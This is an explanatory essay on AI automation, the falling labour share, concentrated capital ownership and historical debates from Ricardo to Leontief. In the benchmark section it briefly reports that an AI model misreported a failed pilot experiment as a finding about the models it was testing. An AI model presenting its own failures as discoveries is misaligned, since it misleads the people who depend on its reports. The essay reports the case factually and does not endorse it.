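# AI Automation and the Concentration of Power: Whether Machines Could End the Need for Labour, and Who Would Be in Control

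## What a post-labour order would be, and what control of it means

A post-labour order is an economy in which human work earns a negligible share of income because machines do nearly all production. No country has one. In industrial economies, most households live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund in large part by taxing wages. Paid work also gives people some political influence, because those who do necessary work can stop doing it. Economists have argued for two centuries about whether machinery could end this arrangement. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the argument from factory work to almost every occupation, including those that involve writing, analysis and planning, which earlier machines did not do.

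AI differs from a loom or a tractor partly because it has features of both labour and capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call it "artificial labour". It performs tasks that would otherwise need a worker, yet a company can buy it and invest in making more of it, as with any other equipment. Workers keep their own skills and are paid for using them, but when artificial labour does the same job, the pay goes to whoever owns the system.

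Full automation is the limiting case, in which machines can do every economically valuable task at least as cheaply as people. A post-labour order is defined by income rather than technology, and getting there from full automation takes several steps.

### What machines can do, and what firms do with them

Forecasts of a post-labour order tend to combine three claims: that machines can do the work, that firms replace workers with them, and that wages cease to matter as income. Each can be true without the one after it. For example, software may produce a good translation of a contract while a law firm still pays a translator, because the firm wants someone to answer for mistakes. Or the firm may replace its translators with software, but if they find better-paid work elsewhere, wages matter as much as before.

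As of December 2026, the strongest public AI systems come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2) and Google (Gemini 4). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared these and new Chinese models on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most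 whole jobs. Even at computer work, the systems fall short of a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own routine work, and none met the standard it sets for its staff.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work closer to ordinary paid jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 and representing over 6,000 hours of professional time. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. The best system at the test's launch matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the figure had reached 15.8% by July 2026, with Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2. Success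 did not depend on how long a project takes a person. The systems finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a professional hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Machines may therefore not take over work in order of how hard people find it.

Whether a firm then replaces anyone depends on whether the models' work is good enough for a manager to accept. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the Epoch AI exercise, found that the leading models satisfied 65% of the points on which the group would grade an employee, but that a manager would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. One model set up a pilot experiment so badly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models under test. On a simple chart-making task, however, Fable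 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A firm can therefore save very little labour with models that score 65%, and a good deal more after a modest further improvement.

Price also affects whether machines replace workers. The freelance test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, against an average project value of about $580. Because many attempts failed, each acceptable result would cost around $950 if every attempt used the whole allowance, before paying anyone to pick out the good ones. (Many attempts cost less than the cap, so the true figure is lower.) Kan and colleagues remark that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. For this reason, *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats replacement as a decision made inside the organisation, an intermediate step between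 what the technology could do and what happens in the labour market as a whole. There are signs that some firms have begun to make that decision. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found in US data that companies more exposed to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, went on to post fewer junior jobs. A fall in job postings is weaker evidence of replacement than the abolition of existing jobs, though the effect on young applicants is much the same.

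### Why automation can raise or lower the demand for labour

Economists usually describe automation as machines taking over tasks, and a job as a bundle of tasks. Consider a workshop in which ten people make 100 chairs a week, four of them cutting wood and six assembling. The owner buys a machine that does all the cutting. The workshop now needs only six people to make 100 chairs a week. But the chairs are cheaper to make, and if a lower price lifts orders to 200 a week, the workshop needs twelve assemblers, two more people than before. If orders rise only to 120, it needs about seven. Orders would have to reach about 167 a week for the workshop to need ten people again.

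Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the loss of the cutting jobs the displacement effect. In their account, higher productivity counters this effect, and so does a "reinstatement effect", the creation of new tasks at which people have the advantage. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples of such new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the balance had shifted over the three decades before 2019, as displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement weakened.

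*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a computer model in which workers end up with about 40% of income if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks keep pace with automation, so their share stays well above zero in both cases.

Under full automation, extra orders would no longer help the chair-makers, because no step would need a person. Once a machine also assembles the chairs, the workshop can sell a thousand a week and hire nobody. New tasks would not help them either, since by definition machines could do those as cheaply. People would find work only where a buyer wants a human being, the law requires one, or they accept a wage low enough to undercut the machine.

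### The labour share and the capital share

Suppose a firm earns 100 in a year after paying for its materials, and pays 60 in wages and 40 to its owners. Its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. For a whole country, the labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of productive assets. In the United States the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026).

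The labour share can fall without wages falling. If the firm automates some of its work and earns 150, paying 75 to workers and 75 to owners, the labour share drops to 50% but the wage bill rises by a quarter. If it then earns 1,000 and pays 60 in wages, workers take home what they did at the start, but their share is 6%, which is close to a post-labour order. Someone in that economy who owns nothing still depends entirely on wages, even though wages are now a small part of the economy's income. Much of the political worry about automation is about people in this position.

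Whether capital's share of income rises or falls depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily production can swap capital for labour. Accumulating capital raises capital's share if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), where the substitution is between workers and AI, the labour share falls at any value above 1, but wages fall only above a second, much higher threshold, outside the range of existing estimates. Those estimates come from economies that still needed human labour, so they are a doubtful guide to a post-labour economy.

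*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers three cases. If AI remains a tool, or if it fully automates some essential tasks but leaves others to people, the supply of human work limits output, and labour keeps a substantial share of income. If AI can perform all essential tasks, output is limited instead by physical capital such as robots and compute (the chips and data centres on which AI is trained and run). Labour's share of income then tends towards zero and capital's towards 100%. On this account, workers' share depends heavily on whether people are still needed for the last few essential tasks, so automating 95% of the economy may affect workers very differently from automating all of it.

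There can also be a long period in between. Edhan and Hellman show that total pay to labour can shrink because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average wages would therefore not reveal the decline.

The shift from wages to capital matters for inequality because capital is distributed much less equally. Growiec and colleagues point out that everyone has one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything).

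### Four kinds of control

Control of a post-labour order can mean at least four things. One is ownership of the shares, robots and compute that generate income. Another is direction, the power to decide what the AI systems do and which instructions they refuse. In a large company, managers and engineers have this power and shareholders mostly do not. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, so a person can direct the system without owning any part of the company that made it.

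Rule over the state is a third kind of control, because a government can tax the owners, regulate the directors or seize the machines. Where a government gets its money may affect how it behaves. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and not on taxing its people's work, needs their cooperation less. A state living on the profits of AI might resemble it.

The fourth is the ability to refuse or remove those who direct the machines. Voters can dismiss a government, and voting shareholders can dismiss a board. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have a less formal power, leverage, which is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need. Automation can directly weaken leverage, because a strike is not much of a threat when a machine can do the strikers' work tomorrow at the same cost.

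A person can have one of these kinds of control without the others. Suppose one company's machines do most of a country's production, and a public wealth fund (a publicly owned fund that holds shares or other assets) owns half the company in non-voting stock and pays every citizen a dividend. A citizen may live very well. She has an indirect claim on the assets, but no direct say in what the company's systems do and no job from which to strike. She can influence the company only through the state, and only as long as her vote affects what the state does. An engineer at the company might own no shares but still be able to refuse to switch a system on.

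Proposals for sharing the income differ in the same way. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Universal basic capital is a grant to everyone of assets that produce income, such as shares. Growiec and colleagues point out that taxing nearly all capital income and paying it out equally in cash would give people the same incomes as dividing the capital itself equally. But under the tax, a small group would still hold the capital and would have a motive to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than profits. Two countries with the same income statistics could therefore have very different prospects. Even if everyone held equal shares, most people would have no control over the machines unless the shares came with votes that could influence decisions.

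All four kinds depend on the systems doing what the people directing them want. Growiec and colleagues also consider a future in which autonomous AI manages the proceeds of its own work. In that future, human ownership could become a formality.

### Five positions

Writers on the subject take five main positions, which overlap enough that one person can hold two or three of them.

- Owners of capital would take nearly all income, because machines would do the work and a minority own the machines.
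- Ordinary people would lose political power, because governments and companies that no longer need their work, taxes or military service would have less reason to heed them.
- Automation makes common ownership of production and distribution by need possible, an idea that both advocates and critics call AI communism.
- Private owners competing for customers would deliver abundance to all, and eventually post-scarcity, a condition in which ordinary goods are so cheap to make that nobody needs to ration them by price.
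- Human work would keep its value, because some tasks will stay out of the machines' reach or because people will go on paying for the human part of them.

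## Earlier arguments about machines and workers, from Ricardo to Leontief

All five positions have predecessors in arguments about earlier machines. By the 1820s, economists disagreed about whether a worker who lost a job to a machine would find other work. Much of the disagreement was about where the money to employ that worker would come from.

### How a machine can shrink the fund that pays wages

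David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, at first believed that machinery benefited every class. Suppose a new machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Some stocking-makers lose their jobs. But their employer still has his capital, and Ricardo assumed he would use it to make something else, which would take as many workers as before. He withdrew this opinion, as far as it concerned workers, in "On Machinery", a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

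His example is a capitalist who farms and makes other necessities with £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and he spends the other £13,000 each year on wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of goods. He consumes £2,000 of that as profit, a return of 10%, and has £13,000 left to hire them again. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. He consumes his usual £2,000 of the necessities, which leaves only £5,500 for next year's wages.

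| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Wage fund | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Goods produced each year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is as rich as before, but he can now hire only 55 workers for every 130 he used to hire. The machine and the smaller workforce need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year, half the previous output, to replace the wage fund and pay his £2,000 profit. Since his profit is unchanged, he has no reason to object to the fall in output. He may well gain, because machinery makes goods cheaper, so his £2,000 buys more, and because whoever uses a machine first earns extra profit until competitors copy it. Ricardo concluded that workers' opinion that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice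 and error".

Workers lose in this example because total output falls, but Ricardo added a case in which they can lose even if output rises. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that the food that supports fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would give him a larger crop. He replaces the fifty men with horses, and some of the men are left without work unless the crop grows enough to pay for them as well.

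Ricardo argued that the state should not discourage machinery. In his example, an invention arrives suddenly and an employer pays for it entirely out of the wage fund. In practice, he wrote, inventions arrive gradually and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings, so demand for labour keeps growing, though more slowly than capital. He added that a country that held machines back would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ no domestic workers. In 1830 the economist Nassau Senior argued in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* that machinery could lower wages only if the people building it would otherwise have made goods for workers, or if it used up more of those goods than it produced.

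### Why displaced workers might find other jobs

J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist and follower of Ricardo, rejected even that. As *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts, he argued that a machine lowers the price of what it makes, which raises demand, and the growing industry rehires the workers it had let go. He wrote in 1821 that no improvement in machinery could reduce the demand for labour. According to an editor's note in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, Ricardo's earlier arguments had convinced McCulloch of this shortly before Ricardo gave up the view himself.

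Critics later named this the theory of compensation. In this theory, customers' spending on other things also helps replace lost jobs. In *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say compared a flour mill with grinding by hand. One pair of millstones does the work of twenty men, who would cost 12,000 francs a year, while the mill costs about 20,000 francs to set up and then lasts. Say thought the most important effect was the gain to people who buy flour. They pay less for bread and can spend the difference on goods that other workers make. Ricardo accepted a further argument, that cheaper goods make it easier for owners to save, and that they use their savings to hire. He even thought these savings would soon make up for the jobs lost. He therefore disagreed with McCulloch on the fairly narrow question of whether machines could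 ever reduce the demand for labour, even for a time.

The argument holds only if customers want enough of the cheaper product, or of something else, to replace the lost work. Displaced workers must also be able to do the new jobs and have something to live on until those jobs appear. And the new spending must go on things that people, rather than other machines, produce.

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx attacked the theory with an example much like Ricardo's. A carpet manufacturer employs 100 workers at £30 a year. He dismisses fifty and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on a machine. According to the theory, this has set capital free to employ the fifty, but the money is now in the machine. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the £500 left over would have hired at most sixteen of them. Machine-makers get some work, but the price of the machine also covers materials and their employer's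 profit, and no new order comes until it wears out. The fifty stop buying food and clothes, so people in those trades may lose work too. If the fifty do find jobs, it is because somebody has invested new capital, and by then the skills they spent years acquiring may be worth little.

Marx accepted that machinery could create employment elsewhere, since four times as much cloth needs four times as much raw material. He also pointed to the hand-loom weavers, whose history doesn't fully support either side. Spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, so weavers could work full time and earned more. This drew people into the trade until there were 800,000 weavers, and then the power loom overwhelmed them. Automating one step raised the demand for people at the next, as with the assemblers in the chair workshop, until a machine could do that step too.

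He also checked where the new jobs were. In the 1861 census of England and Wales, the gas industry, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed 94,145 people, little more than 1% of the roughly eight million he counted as the working population. Domestic servants numbered 1,208,648, about as many as textile factories and mines combined. (Ricardo had listed a greater demand for servants among the benefits workers could expect.)

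The compensation argument held up much better over the long run than Marx expected, although rising average wages did not help the weavers. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief noted that real wages in the United States and other industrial countries had risen steadily for 200 years. He explained the rise by arguing that machines had taken over physical effort but people still had to control and guide them, which took more mental ability as the machinery became more powerful and intricate. On this account, Marx's forecast failed largely because machines replaced only some tasks and made people more valuable at the rest.

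### Marx's fear and Marx's hope

Later in *Capital Volume 1*, Marx also argued that machinery continually produces a pool of unemployed and half-employed people, an "industrial reserve army", which weakens the position of everyone who still has a job. Competition from this pool pushes wages down when business is slow and limits what workers can demand when it is brisk. If wages rise anyway, employers buy more machines. Marx's example was the English countryside in the 1850s, where farm workers had become scarce and weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers complained, brought in machinery, and soon had more labourers than they needed.

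Machines could also defeat strikes, so workers could lose leverage well before they lost their jobs. Marx quoted Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for factories, on the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine. Ure concluded that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility", and he warned workers that striking would only bring the machines sooner.

Today's fear that ordinary people will lose power goes further than Marx's theory. Marx argued that industry grows in sudden bursts and can do so only by drawing on a reserve of unemployed workers, so he described that reserve as a condition of capitalism's existence. Under full automation, no boom would bring the unemployed back to work. They would have no part in production, not even as a threat to those with jobs, and Marx's account of capitalism does not describe such an economy.

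The hope comes from a different text, *The Fragment on Machines*, some twenty pages of Marx's notebooks from 1858. In it he considered what happens as production comes to depend less on hours of work and more on science. He called a society's accumulated knowledge its "general intellect" and saw machines as that knowledge in physical form. The worker steps to the side of the production process and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Hours of labour are then a poor measure of how much wealth a society can produce. A modern example might be a program that ten people write in a year and a hundred million people use. Its usefulness has almost no connection with the ten person-years of work that went into it.

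Marx argued that this puts capitalism in conflict with itself, because competition drives firms to cut the labour in each product to a minimum while the system still measures wealth by labour and makes profit from it. When labour is no longer the main source of wealth, he wrote, production for exchange "breaks down", and free time, in which people can develop their abilities, counts as wealth instead. He approvingly quoted an anonymous 1821 pamphlet that judged a nation truly rich when people worked six hours a day instead of twelve.

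Marx thought workers would have to take over the surplus themselves for this to happen, because capital, left to itself, turns the time that machines save into more work for profit. He also argued that machinery would be useful even if it were not owned as capital, just as gold would be useful even if it were not money. Modern writers who think AI makes common ownership possible often start from these pages.

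There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these passages. According to *Marx against Marx*, the idea of a general intellect appears nowhere else in Marx's writing, and the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital (machines and buildings) and does not fit the rest of his thought. Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces the idea to an 1824 book by the socialist William Thompson, where Marx also found the more pessimistic argument that knowledge can become a power hostile to workers once machines contain it.

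The Fragment's forecast has not come true. Industry has absorbed a great deal of science since 1858, and production for exchange has not broken down. But the condition Marx set, that direct labour should stop being the main source of wealth, has not been met either. Even after its decline, the labour share of US income was well over half in 2019. Machines cut the hours of work needed to produce a yard of cloth or a ton of wheat to very few, and people went to work in hospitals, schools and offices, where they were still paid for their time.

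### Shorter hours, or an income without a job

The British economist John Maynard Keynes accepted that machines would save labour on a huge scale and expected capitalism to adapt. According to The Japan Times (2024), he wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as a talk for a boys' school in 1928 and spent two years revising it. He defined technological unemployment as unemployment that occurs when the discovery of ways to save labour outruns "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He thought the new uses would catch up, and called the unemployment of his day "a temporary phase of maladjustment".

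Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030, which takes growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1% a year. If there were no major wars and no large increase in population, he expected the struggle for subsistence to be over or nearly over. People would still want some work to feel content, so they would share what remained, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

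Despite a second world war and a more than tripling of the world's population, incomes per head in Britain and the United States have risen more than fourfold, so Keynes's forecast of growth came true years early. He was badly wrong about working hours. Leontief put the average American week at over 70 hours a century before he wrote, and 42 by the start of the Second World War, a fall that would have made Keynes's fifteen-hour week look plausible. But in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and that most of the productivity gains since then went to the well-off.

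Partial automation explains why mass unemployment did not become permanent, since other employers had work for people who lost jobs on farms and in factories. It does not explain why people with four times the income still work full time. Keynes supplied one possible reason when he distinguished needs we feel whatever others have from needs we satisfy only by being ahead of others, and said the second kind may be insatiable. Skidelsky's point about distribution is another reason. A rise in average income does not allow someone whose own pay has barely grown to halve her hours. Keynes hardly discussed who would own the machines, though his main illustration of compound interest was a private fortune. He estimated that £40,000 of Queen Elizabeth's share in Francis Drake's plunder, invested in 1580, would have grown by 1930 to roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments.

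In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, an American group whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three upheavals: nuclear weapons, the demand for human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued, in the text printed by the magazine International Socialist Review, that cybernation gave the country almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. But most Americans, it said, could buy goods only if they had a job. People without wages could not buy what the machines could make, so firms did not make it, and more people lost their jobs. The committee blamed "the income-through-jobs link" and proposed that every individual and family should have a right to an adequate income.

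As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than the historical average, while official unemployment stayed at 5.5% or higher. Counting people who had given up looking, it put the number without work at over eight million, double the official four million. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it credited only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. A durable machine already cost, in some cases, a third of one year's wages for the worker it replaced, and the committee expected the price to fall further.

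Within two years US unemployment was below 4%, and it stayed there for the rest of the decade. The committee had mistaken weak demand for a permanent lack of work. This was not a clean test, because the Vietnam War raised military spending, which the committee already regarded as a prop to employment. Computers of the 1960s could control a refinery or run a payroll, but they could not do most of the work of teachers, nurses, salespeople or mechanics, so employers had to hire people when spending rose. Fifty years later, the blog Work's New Age (2014) maintained that the worst effects were only delayed and that there was no good reason to expect full employment this century, but US unemployment fell below 4% again in 2018.

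The memorandum's argument about income does not depend on its timing. If wages stopped reaching most people, they would need some other claim on what machines produce, and the committee was early in saying so. One such claim is a cash income from the state. "Own the Machine", a magazine article of the same year, discussed the same memorandum. CESJ (2012), an American group that campaigns for wider ownership of capital, reproduced the article.

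Much of the committee's own programme aimed to create jobs through public works, housing, and the training of 100,000 more teachers a year. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected in a footnote that this suited the old economy better than the coming one. They expected machines to fill the new conventional jobs too.

### Workers and horses

In 1983 the committee could seem to have been right after all. Time's *The New Economy* reported that 211,000 American car workers, 19% of the industry's blue-collar workforce, were on indefinite layoff, and that the steel industry was running at 42% of capacity. Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. His *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979), based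 on testimony to Congress, had already compared the replacement of workers with that of horses.

Ricardo's farmer had replaced men with horses. Leontief compared workers to the horses, whose role on farms tractors had first reduced and then eliminated. He argued that it is as wrong to assume that a worker who loses one job must be able to find another as it is to assume this of a horse. Lower pay would protect the worker only for a while. Farmers could have delayed buying tractors by cutting their horses' oats, but tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food. Human wages also have a lower limit, which Leontief thought was higher than the limit for horses.

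He had an answer to the objection that new service jobs were replacing factory jobs. People spend more on services as they grow richer, and he argued that this shift, which had nothing to do with computers, was masking the jobs lost to them. He expected the losses to become visible once services made up most of the economy, because the shift would then have to slow and computers were replacing mental work in services even faster than in old industries.

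The comparison's weak point is that horses had little to offer except their strength, so stronger engines left them with almost nothing to do. People who lost physical work could move to mental work. Leontief knew this, but claimed that computers were now closing off that move. He limited his claim to workers who follow "specific instructions" and made an exception for creative imagination, which he thought irreplaceable in art, science and leadership. Much ordinary work lay between those two, including most of what a nurse or a sales manager does, because nobody could write instructions complete enough for a computer of the 1980s to follow.

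American employment grew by tens of millions over the next few decades, so Leontief's forecast about jobs failed, for much the same reason as the committee's. His forecast about income was more accurate. He had predicted that the competitive forces that once raised labour's share of national income would begin to lower it, and the US labour share did fall over the same period.

He also saw a political limit to the horse comparison. If horses had been able to vote, he wrote, the outcome would have been very different, and Congress could easily have found the money to keep twenty million of them at pasture. He proposed shorter weeks, longer holidays and earlier retirement for people, with payments from outside the labour market to make up the lost income. Raising hourly pay to compensate for shorter hours would defeat the purpose by giving employers another reason to automate. All of this assumes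 that voters would keep their influence after employers stopped needing their work.

### A machine that could also do the new jobs

A reply from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, made the usual argument from this history. It said that calling Leontief a Luddite was unfair, but that machines like those the Luddites broke later lifted most people above subsistence for the first time. Anyone who now predicts the end of work has to explain why this time should be different.

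AI could be different if it left no work that only people can do. In each earlier case some such work remained, and the compensation argument relies on it at every step. Ricardo said so openly when he reassured his readers that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", or made without their labour. If no such work remained, the rest of the economics would still operate. Flour would still get cheaper, and people with an income would still spend the money they saved on other things, but machines would make those too. Owners would still invest their profits, but they would buy more machines with them. In Keynes's race between saving labour and finding new uses for it, the new uses would never catch up, because machines could do that work as well. Theobald and Boggs stated this premise in their footnote in 1964, when no machine came close to meeting it.

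No earlier economy had such a machine, so the failed forecasts are weak evidence of what it would do to wages. They are better evidence that capable people can easily believe it has almost arrived. The committee inferred this from a few years of high unemployment, and Leontief wrote during mass layoffs that had much to do with a recession.

In a letter to McCulloch in June 1821, Ricardo considered what would happen if machinery could do all the work that labour does. He wrote that there would be no demand for labour, and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist". To live, a person would have to be able to buy or hire a machine.

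## The case that owners of capital would take nearly all income

Ricardo made the point in one sentence of a private letter. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned it into a full economic argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Their title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They argue that once machines can truly replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute on a very large scale.

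### Why accumulating capital used to help workers

Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes unequal only if that asset earns a large share of all income. Two firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this has almost no effect on the distribution of income. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40% of national income in rich countries. Piketty's argument requires that share to rise as the rich accumulate capital, but Trammell and Patel argue that accumulation on its own has tended to lower it.

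Their reason is that capital needs workers to use it. A third hammer is not much use to a carpenter with two hands. As owners add more equipment per worker, each extra piece adds less to output, so the return on all equipment falls. Workers become more valuable because each has more to work with. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to a few people who hold all the oases in a desert. Each can gain by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they earn less in total from selling far more water, and everyone else gets cheap water.

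There is good evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this to be true at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour. If capital could easily have replaced labour, they would have concentrated on improving capital, because in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, a 1% improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in the workers.

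Piketty's main evidence on the other side came from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarcer relative to output and its share of income fell instead of rising. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the pattern reverses in a study that excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation.

### What a hundredfold increase in capital would do

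The same reasoning can be written as a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from given amounts of capital and labour:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and s is the elasticity of substitution. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. Competing firms pay for a unit of capital what one more unit would add to output, which is a(Y/K)^(1 − r). Multiplying this return by K gives capital's total income, and dividing by Y gives its share:

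capital share = aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

The formula shows why an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. As capital grows, K^r shrinks if the elasticity is below 1, because r is negative, and grows if the elasticity is above 1, because r is positive. At exactly 1, the shares do not change.

Suppose an economy starts with one unit of capital and one of labour, and capital earns a third of income. The owners of capital then accumulate a hundred times as much of it, while the number of workers stays the same.

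| | Start | K = 100, s = 0.5 | K = 100, s = 2 | K = 100, perfect substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.5 | 16 | 34 |
| Capital share | 33% | 0.5% | 83% | 98% |
| Wage | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Yearly return on capital | 33% | 0.007% | 13% | 33% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners with a hundred times as much capital receive about 2% of their former income, while the wage more than doubles. With an elasticity of 2, their income rises fortyfold and they take five-sixths of all income. But the wage quadruples, because a worker with a hundred times the equipment produces more even when the equipment could do much of the job alone. *Resolving the automation paradox* proves more generally that a falling labour share can accompany rising wages. For any amount of capital per worker, some labour share maximises wages, and if labour's actual share is above that level, further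 automation raises wages while reducing the share.

Workers lose this protection if machines are perfect substitutes for them. In the last column of the table, one worker does the same work as two units of capital, so no employer will pay a worker more than the rent on two units. The wage stays at 0.67 however rich the economy becomes. If the machines get cheaper to make, the wage falls with their price.

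*AI industrial takeoff* (2026), an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow, assumes that mass production brings the cost of a humanoid robot's body down to $30,000, from the low hundreds of thousands of dollars today, and values the labour it replaces at $30 an hour. A robot that worked non-stop for one year and then wore out would have cost about $3.40 an hour, plus electricity and computing. A person offering the same work in the same place could not charge much more than that. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) also finds explosive growth with stagnant long-run wages, using a model in which data improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones.

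Trammell and Patel rely on a less extreme assumption. They define full automation as a state in which every product has a machine-made version, or a substitute close enough that buyers do not shift their spending to the human-made one as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. They accept that people might still work, and that wages might even be very high. Their prediction is about labour's share of income, which can approach zero even as the typical worker gets richer.

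### From the capital share to a few large fortunes

A high capital share would not make incomes unequal if everyone owned the same amount of capital. But the US Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.75, the same as if a quarter of the population owned everything in equal parts. For shares in public companies, Trammell and Patel put it at well over 0.9, roughly as if fewer than one person in ten held all the shares in equal parts. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded stock held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares.

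If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100%. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect even greater inequality, because the capital that poor people own is little use for making chips or robots. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in property, typically their own homes, and the land under a cheap house would seldom be worth much without people nearby. In Montana, where few people live, the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture.

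The gap would then widen if the rich kept saving a larger share of their income. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the other reinvests half. After 50 years, the first fortune is more than six times the size of the second. Today the second person can make up some of the difference by working, and the first person's savings slightly raise everyone else's wages. Neither effect would matter much in a fully automated economy.

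Large fortunes have often broken up because the heirs spent them, and new entrepreneurs have overtaken old money. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. Trusts already let people limit how quickly their descendants can spend an inheritance, and AI managers might make such arrangements stricter. If machines also did the work of founding companies, the profits from new companies would go to whoever already owned the machines.

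Richer investors can also buy investments that others cannot. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can hold their shares. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and they connect the rise with companies whose value lies in secret technology. Large investors can pay experts to examine the technology before buying. Small investors cannot, and publishing the details for them would also help competitors.

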